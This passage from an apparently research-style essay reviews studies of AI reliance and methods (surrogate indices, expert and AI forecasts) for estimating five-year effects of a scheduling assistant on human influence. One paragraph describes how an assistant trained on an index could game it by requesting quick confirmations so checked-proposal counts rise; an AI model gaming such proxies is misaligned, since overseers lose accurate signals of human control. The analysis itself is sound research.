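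Two weeks after the break, the two-week group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. They also reported a greater sense of competence and autonomy, a difference that was not present when the break ended. They said they were using AI less, by 0.43 standard deviations, but in the usage records that 326 participants shared, the groups did not differ significantly in messages, sessions or time. People may have believed they had cut down when they had mostly gone back to their old habits.

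The trial's results are harder to generalise for two reasons. Only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week could take part, which probably excluded those who relied on it most. Also, 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group, though Zhao and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for this difference.

People who had used ChatGPT for longer benefited more from the break, while the amount of time they spent on it each day made no difference. Habits that build up slowly over months could explain this, but so could differences between early adopters and later users, because the researchers could not randomise when people first signed up.

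The longest follow-up of a trial covers one year. In 2024, Chandra and colleagues asked one group of people to use a chatbot for social and emotional purposes for at least ten minutes a day over five weeks, while another group used AI as usual. The first group became more attached to the AI, but neither group became measurably more dependent. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, contacted the participants a year later, and 114 of the 149 replied. They found no significant difference between the two groups in dependence, problematic use (use that people struggle to control and that interferes with their lives), loneliness or attitudes to AI.

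This is weak evidence that effects fade. With groups of 69 and 45, the survey could reliably detect only differences larger than about half a standard deviation. There was also no measured rise in dependence during the original five weeks that could later fade. Both groups were free to use AI throughout the following year.

Suh and colleagues also found that people who reported stronger motives for using AI in 2024, whether practical or social, reported more problematic use in 2025. Using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties mainly explained this link, and how often people used AI explained much less of it. Problematic use was still rare, and only 7 of the 114 participants scored above the middle of the scale.

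They also cite two studies that followed workers over a year, with differing results. Ehsan and colleagues (2026) studied cancer specialists and found that early gains in performance could hide a gradual decline in expertise and independent judgement. Kobiella and colleagues (2025) returned to a group of knowledge workers after a year and found that they had become more selective about when to use language models. People can evidently adjust in either direction, so a forecast that assumes steady growth in reliance needs evidence from the setting it covers.

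### Growth and recovery in a reliance model

In Oberman's model, reliance settles at a level set by the ratio of growth per use (η) to fading per round (δ), and at a speed set by their sum. To estimate the two rates separately, researchers would have to measure reliance several times during use and again after use stops. The table shows how close the studies come to doing this.

| Study | Exposure to AI | Measured after AI stopped? | Use for the model |
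|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Daily for 28 days | No | A very rough value for η + δ |
| Kirk and colleagues | Every weekday for four weeks | No, except after a single conversation | Growth of a reliance score |
| Suh and colleagues | Five weeks, then free use | Not applicable, as use could continue | Neither rate |
| Zhao and colleagues | Existing users, who stopped for 14 days | Yes, during the break and after use resumed | Recovery in principle, but usage records too noisy |
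| *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* | 10 to 15 minutes | Yes, at once | An immediate drop in performance, not its recovery |
| Budzyń and colleagues | Routine hospital use | Only in procedures without AI, while AI use continued | A possible drop in skill, not its recovery |

Fang and colleagues' data allow a rough estimate of η + δ. In the model, if each use builds reliance equally, the gap between two people's reliance is multiplied by 1 − η − δ each round. Fang and colleagues found that two participants who were one point apart in dependence after the first week were, on average, about 0.76 points apart at the end of the fourth. The gap shrank by about 1.3% a day over those 21 days, so η + δ would be about 0.013. At that rate, reliance gets halfway to its resting level in under two months and almost all the way within a year, so a five-year forecast would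 depend almost entirely on the resting level.

The estimate could easily be wrong by a large factor. Random error in the first survey makes extreme scores move closer to average later, even if nobody has changed, which makes the estimate of η + δ too large. Lasting differences between people keep their scores apart, which makes it too small. The scale also measures feelings about a chatbot, not the share of a person's decisions that follow its advice. Finally, the sum does not determine the level at which reliance settles, which is 92% with η = 0.012 and δ = 0.001 but 8% with the two values swapped.

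On Kirk and colleagues' reliance score, the gap between emotional and political conversations widened by just under one point a week, or about 0.19 points per session. At that rate, it would reach about 250 points on a 100-point scale after five years, so the growth must level off at some stage, but four weeks of measurements do not show when.

If reliance on AI changes slowly, a one-month study can reveal little about its long-term level. In the scheduling example with η = 0.001, reliance after five years is 84% if nothing fades and 49% if a thousandth of it fades each day, but after 28 days the figures are 2.76% and 2.73%. If individual reliance varied with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a trial would need more than a million people in each group to tell the two cases apart after a month.

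If reliance changes as fast as Fang and colleagues' data suggest, with η and δ both at 0.0065, it would reach about 15% after four weeks of AI use and fall to about 13% after four weeks without it. A trial with a few hundred people per group could detect that drop, under the same assumption about how much people vary. Zhao and colleagues' experiment came close to this design, but it tracked total use instead of the share of decisions that people left to the AI. At δ = 0.0065, two weeks without AI would lower reliance by only about 9% of its starting level, and time spent on ChatGPT probably varies too much for usage records to reveal such a change.

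### Years, institutions and people without AI

Suh and colleagues lost 24% of their participants in one year, and at that rate a five-year study would keep only about a quarter. The people who left were younger and more impulsive, and 74% of them had reported a mental-health condition, compared with 47% of those who stayed, so the remaining sample might miss some of the people most at risk. Suh and colleagues also say that they cannot separate changes in people from changes in the systems people used, and participants in a five-year study would see many new models.

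*When AI performs, what remains?* notes that most research measures individual performance over minutes to weeks, and that researchers have largely inferred the effects on organisations. But an organisation can do worse or better than its members' individual skills suggest. Ten managers may each be able to spot a bad meeting schedule, but nobody will check it if each assumes that another has. Or most of the staff may forget how to plan a week, while one experienced administrator keeps the organisation capable of it.

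To measure the organisation directly, a study could record how many of the assistant's proposals staff change, or how long the office takes to plan a week with the assistant switched off. It would also need many organisations. A trial with 2,000 employees in four companies has only four organisations to compare, which is too few to separate the effect of an assistant from ordinary differences between companies. Companies that already plan to adopt an assistant could introduce it in a random order, so that late adopters served as a comparison for early ones until every company had it.

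People with no exposure to AI are also becoming hard to find. A third of the participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the year before it began. Nearly half of Fang and colleagues' participants already typed to ChatGPT at least a few times a week. Zhao and colleagues recommend withdrawal experiments partly because they need only existing users.

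A withdrawal experiment compares people who stop using AI with people who carry on, so it cannot show what would have happened if they had never started. Suppose a hospital's doctors have lost a fifth of their ability to detect adenomas through using AI, and a two-week break does not restore it. If a trial gave half of them a break and then tested everyone without AI, both groups would do equally badly, and the researchers would find no effect.

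## Estimating effects years ahead from short trials and forecasts

A designer who can't wait five years for a trial could run one for three months and estimate the five-year effect from the results, or ask people with good track records to forecast it. Neither method requires simulating the organisation day by day. Researchers have tried both on questions whose answers later became known.

### Combining short-term proxies

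Doctors often judge a cancer treatment by whether tumours shrink, because waiting to see who survives takes years. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several such short-term proxies into one prediction. Their method needs two sets of data. One is a short trial, in which researchers know who received the treatment and how the proxies changed, but not the long-term outcome. The other is a set of older records that contain both the proxies and the outcome. From the records, researchers estimate the outcome to expect for each combination of proxies:

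$$h(s,x) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,Y \mid S=s,\; X=x\,]$$

Y is the long-term outcome, S the proxies, and X any characteristics that the treatment cannot affect, such as age. The function h is the *surrogate index*. If the trial assigned people at random, the estimated long-term effect is the average index of the treated group minus that of the untreated group:

$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{\text{treated}} h(S_i,X_i)\;-\;\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{\text{untreated}} h(S_i,X_i)$$

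When h is a weighted sum, this amounts to multiplying the trial's effect on each proxy by that proxy's weight and adding the results.

Suppose, for example, that many organisations used an earlier scheduling tool for five years, and that Y is the share of scheduling decisions their staff still settled at the end. Their records give a weight of 0.5 to the share of proposals that staff checked in the third month, and a weight of 0.3 to the share of weeks that staff planned without the tool. In a new three-month trial, the scheduling assistant lowers the first share by 10 percentage points and the second by 5. The estimated effect after five years is

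$$0.5\times(-10) + 0.3\times(-5) = -6.5 \text{ points}$$

The estimate is correct under three assumptions. The treated and untreated groups must be alike at the start, which random assignment takes care of. The relation between proxies and outcome must be the same in the trial as in the records, which Athey and colleagues call *comparability*. And the treatment must act on the outcome only through the proxies, which is *surrogacy*. Formally, if W is 1 for people who received the treatment and 0 for the rest,

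$$W \perp Y \mid S, X$$

so that for two people with the same proxies and characteristics, knowing which of them was treated doesn't help to predict the outcome.

The assistant might also lead managers to stop hiring people who can plan a calendar. This would change neither proxy in the first three months but would lower the staff's influence by another 10 points after five years. The true effect would then be −16.5 points, while the index would still give −6.5. Adding more proxies makes such a gap less likely, but the two data sets cannot reveal it, because no one in them has both a known treatment and a known outcome. Athey and colleagues prove that if the part of the effect that bypasses the proxies is at most c, the true effect lies within c of the estimate. With c at 10 points, the range in this example runs from −16.5 to +3.5, so the designer could not be sure whether the assistant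 raises or lowers the staff's influence.

### Job training and development trials

Athey and colleagues tested the index on GAIN, a Californian programme of the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside, a trial randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Over the nine years that researchers followed them, the programme raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points. The team hid the later results, built the index from 13,725 people at three other sites, and compared its estimate with the simplest alternative, which assumes that the early effect on employment will last.

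| Quarters of data used | Assuming the early effect lasts | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |
| True effect over nine years | 6.4 points | 6.4 points |

The programme's early gains faded, so the simple estimate after six quarters was nearly twice the true effect. The index came close because records from the other sites showed how much early employment was worth later on. With only one quarter of data, the index was too low by a factor of almost six. Its standard error of 0.3 points did not reflect this error, because it measures only random variation in the sample, not failures of the assumptions. Athey and colleagues could tell that six quarters were enough only by comparing the estimate with the nine-year result, and the designer of a penalty would face the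 same difficulty.

The test was also easier than it looks, because the nine-year average includes the six quarters used to build the index. But the estimate was still good even though the comparability assumption failed a statistical test at six quarters, so small violations don't necessarily ruin it. Without the surrogacy assumption, the fact that a person is either employed or not only limits the effect to between −18.6 and +12.4 points, so almost all the information in the estimate comes from that assumption.

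Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, repeated the exercise on nine randomised trials in poorer countries, with outcomes 5 to 20 years after the treatment. The treatments included cash grants in Uganda, psychotherapy in Pakistan and deworming in Kenya. On average the index underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations, whichever statistical method they used to build it. They suspect that missing proxies and errors in the predictive model caused the bias. The index's standard errors were about half those of the real long-term results. The evidence was inconclusive on whether the bias grows with the horizon, which is what a designer would most like to know.

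Bernard and colleagues suggest reading the index as a reasonable lower bound. A lower bound suits a charity deciding whether a grant is worth its cost, but a side-effect penalty based on one would understate harm, which is the more dangerous error. Their result concerns benefits, and nobody has shown that harms follow the same pattern.

### Online experiments

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, used the first 14 days of 200 Netflix experiments, covering 1,098 variants of the company's personalisation algorithms, to predict the average result over 63 days. The resulting surrogate index led to the same statistical conclusion as the full data about 95% of the time. But a rule that always answered "no clear effect" would have agreed about 79% of the time, because that share of the 63-day results was not statistically significant.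 Of the variants that would have been launched based on the index, 79% were clear improvements at 63 days. These launches would have included only 65% of all the clear improvements, but no variant that the full data showed to be harmful.

Index estimates can also be accurate over longer periods. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), estimates of an effect on revenue over 18 months were indistinguishable from the real figure once the researchers had more than a month of data.

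*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) pools the experience of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. They broadly agreed that short-run and long-run effects usually have the same sign, and that it is often hard to improve on an early measurement of the outcome itself. The job-training results fit this if only the sign matters. The early effect on employment had the right sign from the first quarter, but it was a poor guide to the size of the long-run effect.

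Size often changes, and sometimes the sign does too, as in these cases that Sigerson and colleagues collected.

| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook switched off some quality filters for a random group of users | About 0.4% more posts seen after one month | Lower overall activity after two years |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent | More time spent than the control group after a year |
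| YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the comparison group after three months |
| Pinterest added badges | Daily users up 7% | Daily users up 2.5% |
| Pandora changed how many adverts listeners heard | Effect at two months | In some cases more than double after a year |

In each of these reversals, people took time to respond to a service getting better or worse. When Microsoft deliberately made Bing's search results worse in an experiment, people put more effort into refining their queries, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often. The number of searches alone would have made the change look like a success.

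Human influence could follow the same course in the opposite direction. Staff pleased with a new assistant may check its proposals closely for the first few months out of curiosity, so an early trial might show them more involved than before. Reversals are rare on online platforms, but those platforms mostly test small adjustments to a familiar product, not assistants that take over decisions.

Past experiments also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because platforms usually stop experiments early when the effects are very large, good or bad, and keep their longest ones for the most important changes. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment, even for checking an index. When researchers compared a 21-month experiment at Pandora with several observational methods, the methods' estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong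 sign.

### Why a shift in reliance could break the index

A cash grant is given once, but a scheduling assistant keeps making proposals for as long as the organisation uses it. Sigerson and colleagues point out that a permanent change continues to affect the outcome after the trial ends, which violates the classical surrogacy assumption.

In Oberman's model of reliance, a habit that never fades and one that fades slowly look almost the same after a month but differ by 35 points after five years. An index based on reliance in the first month would give nearly the same forecast for both, because its proxies don't include how fast the habit fades.

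*Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) proposes a method for treatments that continue, dropping the assumption that treatment happens only once. Researchers choose intermediate outcomes that capture all of past treatment's influence on the future, then apply the index repeatedly to estimate effects further ahead. Each stage builds on the one before, so errors could compound much as they do in a world model's rollout. Researchers also still have to find intermediate outcomes that leave nothing out.

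Older records can mislead even when the whole effect passes through the proxies. Suppose organisations with attentive managers check more proposals and also keep more influence for reasons unrelated to checking. The records will then overstate how much checking protects influence, because a trial that makes staff check more does not give them better managers. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that such hidden causes inflate the estimated effect. In the worst case, the proxies improve while the long-term outcome gets worse, which statisticians call the *surrogate paradox*.

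Later decisions can distort the records as well. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) considers past data in which good early results led to follow-up investments. The index attributes the benefit of those investments to the early results, so it overstates the effect of a new treatment. The opposite error is more worrying for human influence. If organisations that noticed an early drop in checking responded by retraining their staff, the records would show early drops followed by recovery. An index built from those records would imply that a drop is harmless, even in an organisation that no longer has anyone to do the retraining.

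Institutional change creates a similar problem on a larger scale. A trial in a few departments measures what happens when those departments adopt an assistant while the rest of society stays the same. In the delegation model of *The enrichment paradox*, people hand over tasks faster when others do, so the same early drop in checking would lead to a larger loss once everyone had an assistant. Neither the trial nor the records would cover that situation. No suitable records exist yet anyway, because nobody has followed organisations through five years of using today's assistants. A designer would have to use records of older technologies, such as outsourcing or earlier office software, and assume that people respond to assistants in the same way.

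An index works less well once someone optimises for it. One expert in the workshop described a team that finds a link between users' activity on day 7 and on day 60, and then sends a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 rises but no longer predicts activity on day 60. Athey and colleagues similarly note that clicks on adverts predict purchases until someone writes clickbait. If the designer trained the scheduling assistant to raise an index that counted checked proposals, the assistant could learn to ask staff for a quick confirmation on every item. The index would rise even if staff confirmed everything without reading it.

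### Expert forecasts over 5 to 25 years

Forecasters can use whatever they know, including reasons why this case is different, so they don't need a matching set of old records. But someone has to check how accurate their forecasts are that many years ahead.

The best evidence on 25-year forecasts comes from Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*. They asked 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely particular countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also asked which borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. By 2022 they could score every answer.

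The forecasts were scored with the *Brier score*, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The table compares the forecasters with a guess that nothing will change, and with a guess that gives every country the true average rate of change, which nobody could have known in advance.

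| Question and horizon | No change | True average rate | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

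At 25 years, the nuclear specialists' error was less than half that of the no-change guess. On average, they had given a probability of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that did not. But at five years, the horizon of the scheduling example, they only matched the no-change guess, because few countries had changed status by then. On borders, forecasters beat the no-change guess at every horizon, but specialists did no better than other educated people, and error grew over time 2.5 times as fast as it did for nuclear status.

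Forecasting the loss of human influence over an organisation or a state is probably more like forecasting border changes than forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons. A nuclear programme needs enriched material and engineers, and specialists know which countries have them. Nobody has a comparable list of preconditions for a lasting loss of influence to AI.

Tetlock and colleagues also checked whether people's answers for different horizons fitted together. If an event has a 10% chance in each five-year period, its chance over 25 years is

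$$1-(1-0.1)^5 \approx 41\%$$

Forecasters raised their estimates for longer periods, but usually by less than this formula requires. The same habit would lead them to underestimate a gradual loss of influence, in which a small yearly risk adds up over time.

The researchers acknowledge the study's weaknesses. They chose slow-moving questions to give forecasters a "fighting chance", and the forecasters spent roughly a minute on each country. Answers had to be multiples of 10%, so 65% of them were zero. The scores also depend on the one course that history took. If a nuclear war had happened between 1997 and 2007, the specialists would have scored worse on that question than the others (0.85 against 0.73), because they had thought it less likely. Averaging many people's forecasts helped most at 25 years, which suggests that much of the disagreement at that distance was noise.

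Older long-range forecasts add little. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found many of them too vague to score. Some were precise, such as a 1980 forecast that the world's population would be 6.35 billion in 2000, when it was actually about 6.1 billion. But Open Philanthropy notes that even a precise forecast can become impossible to check if people stop measuring the quantity reliably. This is a risk for forecasts of human influence, since an organisation that has handed over its decisions may also stop recording who makes them.

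Forecasters disagree about AI. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) brought together specialists and superforecasters, people with exceptional records at short-range forecasting. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about long-run threats from AI. Four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, barely changed either group's forecasts. A designer who asked such a panel for an estimate would get two conflicting ones and would have to wait decades to learn which group was right.

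### AI forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a benchmark called ForecastBench, concluded in July 2026 that AI systems have likely caught up with the best human forecasters over short periods (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that superforecasters still led OpenAI's GPT-4.5 on the benchmark in October 2025, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101.

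Bots have also done well on Metaculus, a forecasting platform where they compete with people. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a bot built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came 37th of 551 in the summer 2025 Cup. A bot built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring 2026 Cup, though only 33rd of the 54 who answered most of the questions.

These contests measure a different skill from the one needed to estimate a five-year penalty. The main tournament in Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) restarts every four months, and a smaller one every two weeks. In the spring round, Metaculus scored bots on questions such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Some ForecastBench questions come with a market price, and *The copier line* calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the price they had seen, and none demonstrably beat it. A system could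 therefore do well on those questions by staying close to the market price, but there is no market price for how many decisions an organisation's staff will still make in 2031.

Today's models have no track record on five-year forecasts, because none of them existed five years ago. Developers could get some evidence sooner by training a model only on text from before 2016, say, and scoring its forecasts for 2017 to 2026. This would show how its accuracy falls as it forecasts further ahead, as Tetlock and colleagues' table does for people, provided no later text had leaked into the training data.

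### Prices for versions, warnings for trends

Of the two methods, a designer could use only the surrogate index directly in a penalty. In the example above, the weights of 0.5 and 0.3 convert a change in the staff's habits into a predicted loss of influence five years later, without a rollout. The designer could penalize the assistant for each fall in the index, or compare two versions of the assistant in a three-month trial and reject the one that lowers the index more.

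Which of these is realistic depends on the size of the errors. If influence after five years varied between organisations with a standard deviation of 30 points, the average bias that Bernard and colleagues found would be 1.5 points. A version of the assistant that reduces an organisation's influence by 10 or 20 points would stand out clearly against that, but the effect of a single proposal, perhaps a tenth of a point, would be 15 times smaller than the bias. The index is therefore usable for choosing between versions, and only where older records cover a similar technology. With a new kind of assistant, a fall in the index is a reason for concern, but the size of the fall means little, and Facebook's and YouTube's experience shows that its direction can be wrong too.

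How the designer uses the index also matters. If it enters the assistant's training, the assistant will learn to satisfy the proxies. If people outside the training process use it to decide which version to release, there is less optimisation pressure on it, though a developer who discards versions until one passes is still optimising for the index, more slowly.

Forecasts can't be used to set the penalty for a single proposal. Suppose staff have a 50% chance of still making most decisions in five years, and one proposal lowers this to 49.9%. A forecaster who ignores the proposal is wrong by 0.001, which worsens the expected Brier score by the square of that, or one millionth. That difference is too small to detect with any realistic number of questions, whether the forecaster is a human or a machine. A penalty also needs two forecasts, one with the assistant and one without, and only one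 can be scored because only one of the two futures will happen. Organisations could solve this second problem by introducing the assistant in randomly chosen departments, asking for a forecast for each group, and scoring both.

Forecasts are more useful for questions that an index leaves open. A panel could estimate whether other institutions will adopt similar assistants within five years, which determines whether records from a time of little delegation still apply. It could also estimate the probability that staff will settle fewer than half of the decisions by a given date. For five-year forecasts, the first check would be whether the panel is more accurate than a guess that nothing will change, since Tetlock and colleagues' nuclear specialists were not.
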